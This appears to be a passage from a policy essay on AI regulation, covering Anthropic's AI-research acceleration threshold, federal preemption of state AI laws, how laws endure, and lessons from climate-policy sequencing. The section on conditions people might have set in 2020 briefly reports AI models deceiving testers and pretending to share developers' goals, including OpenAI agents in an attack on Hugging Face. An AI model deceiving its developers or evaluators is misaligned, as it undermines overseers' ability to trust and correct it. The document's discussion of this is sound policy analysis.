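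This record is stronger evidence against voluntary triggers than against triggers in general. Anthropic dropped the pause because its rivals weren't bound by it. A statute would bind every developer in the country, though not those abroad. A statute is also harder to revise than a company policy. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy from 2023 to 2025 and four more between February and May 2026, and another took effect in July.

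### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains in detail. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at its baseline rate. The baseline is the pace of progress in the period when AI gave little help, including the fastest pace the company sustained in that period. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further. A separate test covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. The company says its latest model is not close to passing that test.

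Anthropic's statements changed within about two weeks. In its 26 October filing for a stock market listing, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

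Others thought the threshold might already have been crossed. Cotra, writing independently of METR and without having seen the redacted evidence, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it. The company's public risk report in August had put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated from the private version that one set of indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were. The level of certainty a rule requires may therefore matter more than the threshold itself. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. A rule that takes effect when nobody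 can rule out a crossing would have taken effect in July, but not one that requires a crossing to be more likely than not.

The words "or expects" were useful because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. But the phrase also makes the decision harder to check because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. A law triggered by expected capabilities would have to require developers to give such forecasts to a regulator in confidence.

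Anthropic has kept the threshold but mostly dropped the penalty for missing protections, so meeting the threshold does not oblige it to stop anything. According to Zinner, the company plans to record its critical development work and use AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems. It also plans more security research, alignment testing and risk reports. It has stricter recommendations for the industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

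Other companies use their own definitions. FutureSearch reports that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for AI research as not reached. Because each company writes its own threshold and judges its own models, the two announcements don't show which company is further ahead. A regulator would have to apply one definition to both companies.

### Conditions people might have set in 2020

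Some people who want AI development to pause think a cautious person in 2020 would have written if-then commitments whose triggers included AI deceiving people or pretending to share its developers' goals. Models have now done these things or come close, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. These people argue that developers should therefore act as if they had made the commitments and stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections.

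The argument's weakness is that its list is written in hindsight and binds nobody. Supporters can include the conditions that look alarming now and leave out those that AI met without much harm. People have also learned since 2020 that a model can deceive its testers in one experiment without being able to do serious damage elsewhere. Such deception is a reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't settle whether all development should stop.

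The argument is more persuasive as a warning about how people treat a condition once it is close to being met. Each new ability can seem ordinary by the time it arrives, and whoever wrote the threshold may find good reasons to change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes it covers, and the company said it had met the threshold three months later. The update may well have been an improvement, but the company was changing a rule that would bind itself. Legislators could guard against this by letting an agency make a threshold stricter on its own but requiring a vote to loosen it. Companies would then wait longer for relief if a threshold turned out to be too low.

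## Keeping a measure in force once it is adopted

Requiring a vote to loosen a threshold protects a rule from its regulator, but not from the legislature. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, but no company ever had to comply with it. Legislators first postponed its start to June 2026, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement built around giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original Act, and the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled.

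### Six ways to lose a measure

| Threat | Example | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Colorado replaced its AI Act before it applied | Legislators postpone the start date or reopen the text before anyone has had to comply |
| Preemption | A 2026 draft in Congress would have displaced California's SB 53 | A federal bill bars state rules before a federal regulator is ready to take over |
| Litigation | xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on software that undresses people in pictures | A company or the Justice Department attacks a similar law in another state |
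| Delay | Utah moved the start of a social media law to July 2027 | Officials miss deadlines for standards or appointments |
| Underfunding | Congress gives the federal AI testing centre $15 million a year | The budget is far below what the new duties would cost, or posts stay vacant |
| Narrow interpretation | California officials decided that SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face | Officials leave the first difficult case outside the law or accept filings with little in them |

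Underfunding and narrow interpretation are the easiest to miss because they leave the text of the law unchanged. Congress can authorise money without providing it. The draft federal law discussed below would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre, but the centre would have received the money only if Congress had also appropriated it.

Companies can start submitting filings with little detail within weeks of a law taking effect. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

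A lawsuit can change a law without a judgment, as in Colorado, but states that defend their laws in court sometimes win. Minnesota's nudify ban took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days earlier, arguing that the ban violated freedom of speech, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that in September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. Because the judge relied mainly on the delay, other states can learn little from the ruling about whether such bans are constitutional.

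### The fight over preemption

Preemption threatens more laws at once than a repeal or a lawsuit does, because a single federal clause can displace the laws of every state.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that restricted AI, while sparing laws that made AI easier to use. Supporters cut the period to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Leicht thought the fight was much closer than the vote suggests.

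A president can't repeal a state law, so President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

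The administration has had more effect through pressure. In February 2026 a White House office told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier AI. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House didn't end the career of the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, who later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

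In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Colorado had already repealed its law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), but the proposal could still discourage other states from passing similar laws.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models.

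The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, rejected the draft the same day. Its *STATEMENT* (2026) said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Less than two weeks later, Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who wrote to oppose the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against a wide range of state laws.

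Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced the draft. In July they moved its main provisions on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, where preemption is narrower but has no end date, and in November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

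### What each side would have gained

The 2025 moratorium offered almost nothing in return for the state laws it would have blocked, while the Great American AI Act would have given both sides something they wanted. Companies would have escaped differing state rules on how they develop models, along with any stricter rules states might have passed over the next three years. People worried about catastrophic risks would have gotten nationwide duties and a federal regulator to enforce them.

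Bullock considered this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. Its main advantage over the state laws was that it would have let the Commerce Department make rules. The department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would have dealt with xAI's thin one, and could have licensed auditors and revoked their licences. Illinois also requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, and companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects those auditors to compete by causing companies the least trouble.

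The draft was stricter than state law in places. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers.

Bullock nevertheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because nobody could tell how many state laws it would displace. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists only five: the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on training data, and part of another on watermarks. Bullock expected courts to find that the draft displaced more. It defined development broadly enough to include training, fine-tuning and the decision that a model is safe to release,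 and its phrase "specifically regulating" had not appeared in any earlier federal law.

Courts often judge a state law by what it does, whatever its drafters call it. California once banned the sale of certain pork on animal-welfare grounds, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that only the federal government could. A state law on chatbots and children could fail for the same reason if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thought that most of the draft's critics in AI safety would have supported it or become neutral if an amendment had clarified that it preempted only the frontier laws.

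### Why a three-year freeze costs more when AI changes quickly

The frontier laws of 2025 and 2026 were first steps, and Bullock worried most that a freeze would block the stricter state laws that would otherwise follow in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The harm from a freeze therefore depends on how often states would have needed to change their rules.

Suppose a rule needs revising whenever AI time horizons have grown eightfold, which takes three doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, a three-year freeze would block one revision, due after 21 months, and time horizons would grow about 35-fold during the freeze. If each doubling takes four months, the freeze would block three revisions, due after 12, 24 and 36 months, and time horizons would grow 512-fold.

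The wait could also last longer than three years. If the draft had become law in January 2027, the freeze would have ended in January 2030. A state that then moved as fast as California did with SB 53 would have had a new rule in force in January 2031. States might have struggled to prepare one earlier, because the draft would have stopped them from establishing or enforcing such laws.

A federal regulator that revised the rules on time would solve much of this problem. The draft gave the Commerce Department power to update them, but the first official recommendations on key definitions weren't due until January 2028, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A state considering such a bargain should therefore care more about who can strengthen the national standard, and whether they are likely to, than about how strict it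 is at first.

### The case for one national rule

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono 2026, Cato Institute) argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules with a single standard. It cites experience with earlier digital technologies as evidence that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that federal preemption of state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the tech trade group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which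 131 became law.

Those 131 laws cover many uses of AI, so the count is a poor measure of frontier regulation. Only three states have frontier laws, and their transparency provisions are nearly identical. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can probably manage the differences. The complaint is stronger against laws such as California's training-data law, which has no size threshold and so also applies to startups and open-source developers.

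A better argument for a national rule is that the federal government is better able to regulate AI than the states are. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Bullock agrees that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority for the most difficult oversight. In June 2026, the government lacked a suitable statute and used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. A federal law could have given the government clearer authority to act and guaranteed Anthropic a fair process.

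But Congress could meet the need for federal capacity without banning state laws, by creating the regulator and letting states pass stronger laws. Preemption may be needed to win enough votes to create the regulator, but that political argument became weaker when Obernolte's own co-sponsor proposed to protect stronger state laws.

### What makes a measure last

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed several American reforms for years after Congress adopted them. Airline deregulation lasted because airlines rebuilt their routes around it and Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left in place the lobbies and committees that had created them, and later Congresses added new tax breaks. A law is more likely to survive if people reorganise their work around it and its opponents lose the means to undo it.

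Frontier AI laws start at a disadvantage because companies feel the cost immediately, while the public can't see a disaster that didn't happen. Parents' groups defend child-safety laws, which is one reason Bullock thought it unwise to preempt them. Mandatory audits would create an industry of auditors with a strong interest in keeping the requirement. However, auditors paid by developers might defend the requirement while making the audits easier to pass, so their independence also matters for durability.

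A law with its own staff and budget has people who know how to use it, but a hostile administration can leave their posts empty without asking Congress to repeal anything. The Great American AI Act draft partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general receive companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal duties themselves. States could then have kept enforcing those duties if the federal agency stopped.

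Adopting a measure in several places protects against its repeal in any one of them. If California repealed SB 53, developers would still have duties in New York and Illinois. But Congress can preempt all of these state laws with one clause. It cannot preempt the EU's duties on general-purpose models, so they protect against preemption better than a fourth state law would.

A federal floor, meaning a minimum standard that states may exceed, protects stricter state laws from preemption, but someone has to decide which laws are stricter. Under the June draft, developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the states count fewer events as incidents, because they generally require actual harm. A state law could be stricter about deadlines but weaker about coverage, and a company could ask a court to strike it down. Congress could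 avoid much of this litigation by requiring that laws be compared one duty at a time, or by naming an agency to decide.

### Leaving room for revision

The features that make a good law hard to remove also protect bad laws. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of the environmental impact statements that American law requires for many federal projects. A statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, yet government auditors found little information on whether the process is worth it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend that legislators build revision into AI laws from the start.

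| Method | How it can protect a good rule | How it can preserve a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause: the rule expires unless legislators renew it | Cautious legislators accept a strict rule because it is temporary, and each renewal gives it fresh support | Legislators renew it out of habit, or because companies have already paid to comply |
| Scheduled review: officials must assess the rule by a set date | Officials publish evidence of its benefits and fix faults before opponents can use them to demand repeal | The agency treats the review as a formality and the rule then looks approved |
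| Delegated update: an agency may change the details | Definitions keep up with the technology without a new vote | Small adjustments keep a badly designed rule going, or the agency favours the companies it oversees |

A sunset clause helps only if legislators are more likely to renew good rules than bad ones. Suppose they vote every three years and renew good rules 80% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time. After three votes, a good rule has a 51% chance of surviving (0.8³) and a bad one 6% (0.4³). Without a sunset clause, if legislators had a 3% chance of repealing any rule each year, both would have a 76% chance of surviving those nine years. The clause removes most bad rules, but also about half of the good ones. If political deadlock cut the chance of renewing a good rule at each vote to 50%, only about 13% of good rules would survive three votes.

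A useful rule can expire because Congress is deadlocked over something else. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules. Roll Call reports that its long-term renewal stalled partly because of political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency.

Reviews avoid that danger because the rule stays in force while officials examine it. Dickinson and Frazier want the statute to specify who conducts each review, what the reviewers measure and which findings lead to revision or repeal, so that the review doesn't become a formality. For a frontier AI law, three years between reviews would span five to nine doublings, so the first review should come much sooner.

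Delegated updates are the fastest of the three, but a law may allow them in only one direction. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill would have let a Commerce official raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers it covers. The summary mentions no power to lower them. The official could have released companies that no longer posed a serious risk, but a small developer with a dangerous model might have stayed outside the law until Congress acted.

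Dickinson and Frazier also recommend sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until the agency can enforce it. But opponents could keep the rule from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the agency. A sunrise clause is better suited to preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill would start preemption immediately. Delaying preemption until the federal audit system works would avoid the gap in protection described earlier. It would also give companies that want a single national rule a reason to lobby for the system's funding.

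Sunset clauses suit bans on state laws better than they suit safety duties, because Congress may not agree on a renewal. States can act again once a ban expires, whereas the public has less protection once a safety duty does. The Great American AI Act draft was right to put its sunset on the ban and make the federal duties permanent, even if three years was too long for the ban to last.

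## Whether small first steps lead to larger ones

A law can stay in force for decades without leading to a stricter one. Advocates who accept a disclosure law today in the hope of a blocking power later are making a prediction about politics. Climate policy is a useful test of such predictions because many governments subsidised clean energy for years before they charged for carbon emissions.

### How an early policy can make room for a stricter one

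Most economists favour a carbon price, meaning a tax on emissions or a market in emission permits, because it usually cuts emissions at the lowest cost. Few governments start with one. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, describe four barriers that keep early climate policies weak:

- Cost: stricter targets need more expensive technology, and badly designed policies waste money.
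- Distribution: a few well-organised industries pay while everyone shares the benefits, so opponents organise more easily than supporters.
- Institutions: agencies may lack expertise or public trust, and somebody may be able to veto the policy.
- Free riding: a place that acts alone bears the cost, while other places share the benefits and may attract its businesses.

In a ratcheting-up sequence, an early policy lowers one of these barriers and a stricter policy follows. Pahle and colleagues also describe "ratcheting out", in which the later policy covers more industries or places.

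A policy can be only as strict as the most restrictive barrier allows. Suppose each barrier limits strictness to some level on a scale from 1 to 10. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Cost | Distribution | Institutions | Free riding | Strictest possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| After technology gets cheaper | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| After regulators get training instead | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

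Cheaper technology raises the limit only from 3 to 4, because weak institutions then become the main obstacle. Training regulators has no effect on the limit until costs fall too. A worthwhile first step can therefore fail to lead to larger ones if it doesn't lower the main barrier. It can also raise another barrier. A carbon price, for example, keeps total costs down but can lose public support by increasing energy bills.

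Pahle and colleagues set three conditions for claiming that a sequence worked. Researchers must show that a barrier existed, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result.

Germany's support for solar power meets these conditions fairly well. In 2000 solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, so cost was a barrier. The government guaranteed producers a fixed price, which gave manufacturers a protected market to learn in, and costs fell steeply. Germany then raised its target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30% for 2020 and set one of at least 80% for 2050. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because global demand was also pushing costs down and Germany might have been able to raise its targets anyway.

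The policy's success also created a cost problem. As people installed more solar panels, the surcharge on electricity bills rose from about €36 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €53 in 2013. The government preserved the policy by replacing the fixed price with a premium that it now sets through auctions. By 2016 it had also fully or partly exempted more than 2,100 companies from the surcharge, which together used about a quarter of the country's electricity.

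Groups that support one stage of a policy sequence can oppose the next. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy industry resists a stricter carbon price because it would replace the industry's subsidies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, also warn that this kind of sequence can overpay the industries it creates and lock in poor choices.

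### The four barriers in AI oversight

Strict rules burden AI developers mainly by making them build safeguards and delay releases. An early requirement can make safeguards cheaper by forcing somebody to develop them. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives an example from Anthropic, where he led the latest major revision of the company's safety policy. He believes the earlier policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into giving advice on chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy.

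Once one company has shown that a safeguard is practical, legislators can more easily require it of everyone. Karnofsky says regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. But in February he thought no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Some safeguards may also not become practical in time. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed hackers within about two years without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree.

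The distribution barrier is much the same in AI as in climate policy. A handful of AI companies would pay for strict oversight and can afford lobbyists, while the people it protects are scattered. Governments can respond by exempting some potential opponents, as Germany did with its surcharge and as California's disclosure law does by exempting smaller companies from its main duties. Governments can sometimes withdraw such concessions later. The EU, for instance, first gave power companies free emission permits and later made them buy permits at auction.

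Small first steps probably help most by building institutions. California's Air Resources Board had spent decades regulating air quality before it took on climate policy, so it already had expert staff and a long relationship with the legislature. The state's agencies also developed some energy rules before legislators wrote them into statute. A voluntary AI testing programme could become law in the same way, provided officials run tests and learn from them.

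Free riding is harder to address with a domestic disclosure law. Concern about it was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, and governments have the same concern about other countries. Disclosures about American models do little to reassure an American legislator who worries about Chinese ones. Research on verification technology addresses free riding more directly.

Small steps can spread within one country. Pahle and colleagues suggest that a patchwork of state rules may hamper business enough that a higher level of government sets a common rule. American car standards developed partly in this way. Federal law lets California ask to set stricter standards, other states may copy them, and federal standards have repeatedly risen afterwards. But the AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have removed the patchwork of state AI rules without replacing it with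 a national safety standard.

### What climate policy shows about order

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) is the broadest test of the theory, covering the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. The researchers sorted national climate policies into eight types, including subsidies, regulations, research funding and carbon pricing, and six sectors, such as transport and industry. For each pair of policy types, they checked which one countries tended to adopt first, then combined the results into an overall order.

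Fifteen of the countries had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In 12 of them, carbon pricing came last of the eight types, and in the other three it came fifth or seventh. If the order were random, it would have come last in about two. But the 15 cases are not fully independent, because five of the countries adopted the EU's emissions trading system together in 2003.

Linsenmeier and colleagues also counted how many of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Countries had used an average of 29.5 when they adopted a carbon price, while those without one had used an average of 23.9 by the end of 2020. To compare countries in the same year, the researchers paired each adopter with a randomly chosen country that had not yet adopted a carbon price, and repeated this 1,000 times. Adopters had used about 11 more combinations on average, a statistically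 significant difference.

These figures are much stronger evidence that policies come in this order than that the earlier ones cause the later ones. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies first to prepare for it, in which case the plan explains the subsidies. Rich countries may also adopt more policies of every kind. When Linsenmeier and colleagues controlled for national characteristics, the link between earlier policies and carbon pricing weakened, and they do not claim that it is necessarily causal. Governments may also simply do the easy things first and the hard things last, without the easy things contributing to the hard ones.

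Some of the results suggest that earlier policies helped. Countries that had used more policy combinations tended to start with a higher carbon price, which fits the idea that those policies had lowered barriers, but removing individual countries from the sample weakens this pattern. Recent adopters had used fewer combinations than early ones, after allowing for differences between countries. They may have benefited from technology that other countries had made cheaper, or copied policies that others had tried. A government that regulates AI late might likewise be able to skip steps that California has already taken.

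The study also draws this order only from countries that eventually adopted a carbon price. Measuring how often small steps lead to larger ones would require counting how many of all the countries that took the small steps went further. Many had not by the end of 2020, when about 150 countries had no national carbon price, including several of the largest emitters, which had already used as many other types of policy as the adopters had. The study also leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Denmark because their policy data were incomplete. These countries were among the first to price carbon, so they are the most likely to have done so without a long series of earlier policies.

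An AI study that looked only at California would have the same flaw. It should also include Colorado, whose broad law never took effect.

### Who would profit from stricter AI rules?

When countries adopted a carbon price, their other climate policies had already been in place for an average of 5 to 18 years. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they would double about 9 times in 5 years and 31 times in 18. If they double every four months, they would do so about 15 and 54 times. If AI oversight needs as long to build support, its first steps will be obsolete before the later ones are adopted.

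The most important difference may be what happened during those years. In Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, law professor Eric Biber argues that early climate policy should create new interest groups, mainly by subsidising investment in particular clean industries. Companies that have built wind farms want to protect them, so they lobby for more climate policy, which leads to more wind farms. Political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this a "green spiral". In 2010, California's clean energy companies helped defeat a ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules.

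Three industries might play this role for AI, but each has mixed interests:

- Evaluators would earn more if the law required more tests, but those whom developers choose and pay have little reason to want a higher standard.
- Insurers could benefit from incident reports, which would help them set prices, and from safety rules that reduce claims. But they can also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI disasters, which would leave them with little reason to lobby about the worst risks.
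- Security firms could sell better protection for model weights. They also want early access to the most capable models to find flaws in software, so they might oppose rules that delay releases.

All three differ from solar companies in another way. A solar farm takes customers from a coal plant, so the growth of the solar industry weakens the opponents of climate policy. An AI evaluator needs AI companies as customers and does better when they grow.

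Developers could support stricter rules that they already follow and their rivals don't. Getting companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily is therefore useful, but it probably won't lead them to support rules that would slow all of them down.

### The argument about small demands

Supporters of modest demands expect that helping to pass a workable law will give an organisation credibility with legislators and teach its staff how to draft bills and win votes. They also expect it to bring allies, since people who would never support a licensing system may support protection for whistleblowers. California's experience gives some support to this view, because two groups that sponsored its disclosure law are now sponsoring much stricter bills.

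Critics reply that modest demands draw legislators' attention away from stronger ones. They also worry that a weak law makes the public and politicians feel that the problem has been dealt with.

Leicht adds that advocates undermine themselves if they call AI the riskiest technology in history and then ask for a few reporting rules. A politician who accepts that description will usually want a solution of matching size, and one who doubts it gets a reason to think the advocates don't believe it either. Leicht considers "we should at least..." a weak slogan. He thinks opponents of the 2025 moratorium had a harder fight because they couldn't say what broad legislation they hoped to pass.

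After some readers objected, Leicht conceded that many lukewarm supporters will prefer the least ambitious proposal. But his argument concerns the few politicians who draft bills, raise awareness and make an issue their own. He thinks they need a solution they can campaign on.

Part of the disagreement is resolved by this distinction, since advocates do better with an ambitious programme when recruiting a sponsor and with a modest bill when seeking the last few votes. They can offer both by presenting a disclosure bill as the first part of a programme and naming the later parts. They can now point to several detailed bills, although those bills might still turn out to be badly designed.

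An early step can also tie an issue to one party. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was fairly modest, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Some advocates think the order turned Republicans against AI safety, while others think the hostility was mostly to Biden and would fade. The frontier AI bills that Republicans have since sponsored in Congress and Utah are evidence for the second view.

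### Did company commitments displace work on laws?

In early 2026, just after Anthropic removed its promise to pause, advocates argued about whether they had spent the previous three years on the wrong small step, if-then commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded to Karnofsky's post there by calling the whole effort a huge waste of resources.

According to Habryka, the field had a choice in about 2023. Advocates could tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for direct limits, or they could ask companies and governments to promise to adopt limits if certain dangers appeared. Most asked for promises. Habryka estimated that around 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to this approach, including work at the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. He argued that this left too few people to make the case for regulation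 directly to policymakers.

He also thought the commitments had relieved pressure on Anthropic. He recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz similarly describes people who feared AI but accepted its continued development because they believed the company would stop if it became too dangerous. These are personal recollections, but they describe what critics of small demands fear.

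Karnofsky disagreed about both the politics and the resources. He had seen almost no political support for deliberately slowing AI down, but the idea of testing for dangers and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behaved and influenced California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because it would have prevented useful safety research and hardly reduced the risk of catastrophe.

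On resources, Karnofsky replied that interest in evaluations predated if-then commitments and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. A METR employee said that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time jobs in technical AI safety. Another participant listed 14 people at METR with long-standing ties to the field. Habryka first suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work revolved around its policy, then revised this down to perhaps 15–20% of the company's work. The 60% estimate is therefore best treated as a guess.

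The two also measured success differently, so they could both be right. Karnofsky pointed to laws that had passed, which are mostly about disclosure, while Habryka pointed to proposals that would restrain companies directly, such as bans on new data centres and the liability rules in the vetoed SB 1047.

Karnofsky's claim about political appetite is weaker now that bills in Congress and California propose limits on the pace of development. The bills don't prove that Habryka's strategy would have worked in 2023, because legislators wrote them after a series of serious incidents and might have ignored the same demands three years earlier. The stronger criticism of the company commitments is that they did little about free riding, even though they could lower the cost and institutional barriers.

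### How radical and moderate demands affect each other

If some advocates demand a halt to AI development, others who ask for audits may look more reasonable, or the public may reject both groups. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* explains that it can help or harm moderate groups. A group counts as radical if outsiders see its goals, language or tactics as less legitimate.

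In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the campaign. Within two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also supported and identified with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, more than before. Because there was no control group, something else could have influenced both changes.

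Experiments avoid that problem but use invented stories. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain a fake news article about a campaign over university catering, and 455 Americans one about a campaign against fracking. According to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, the British participants read about a nonviolent movement, a violent one or one with a radical flank. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British study, but in the American study it instead reduced support for the radicals, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

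However, in six other experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. The movements studied included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two later studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The disruptive tactics damaged the activists' image, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for climate action.

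The studies suggest that radicals mostly hurt their own standing and sometimes help moderates, with some risk to the wider cause. But they mainly compare tactics, while AI advocates mostly disagree about demands. Two earlier online experiments with 2,772 people tested tactics and demands separately, and found that radical tactics made a moderate group more popular but radical demands did not. If that holds for AI, a lawful campaign for a pause may do little to make audits more popular.

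Legislators may react differently from the public. A senator bargaining over a bill might accept audits more readily if the alternative is a cap on computing power. None of these studies measured votes in a legislature, so advocates shouldn't count on that effect. They should also avoid attacking each other's proposals in ways that opponents can quote against both.

### Tests before accepting a compromise

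An advocate offered a weak law has to weigh its benefits against any damage to the chances of a stronger one. In simplified form, accepting is better if

s + p₁ × V > p₀ × V

Here s is the value of the weak law on its own and V is the additional value of a strong one. The chance of getting the strong law later is p₁ if the advocate accepts the weak law and p₀ if they refuse it. If s is 10 and V is 100, the advocate should accept unless doing so would cut the chance of a strong law by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody can measure that change precisely, but six questions can show whether it is likely to be positive or negative:

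1. Which barrier does the weak law lower, and is that barrier holding back the strong one? A law that trains regulators won't help much if the regulators are ready and lobbying is the obstacle.
2. Who will want the next step? The advocate should be able to name a group that would gain from stricter rules and could influence legislators in time.
3. What does the compromise rule out? A freeze on state laws is an obvious cost, but exemptions matter too. Pahle and colleagues note that exemptions for old power plants proved hard to reverse, and the same could happen with exemptions for AI models already on the market.
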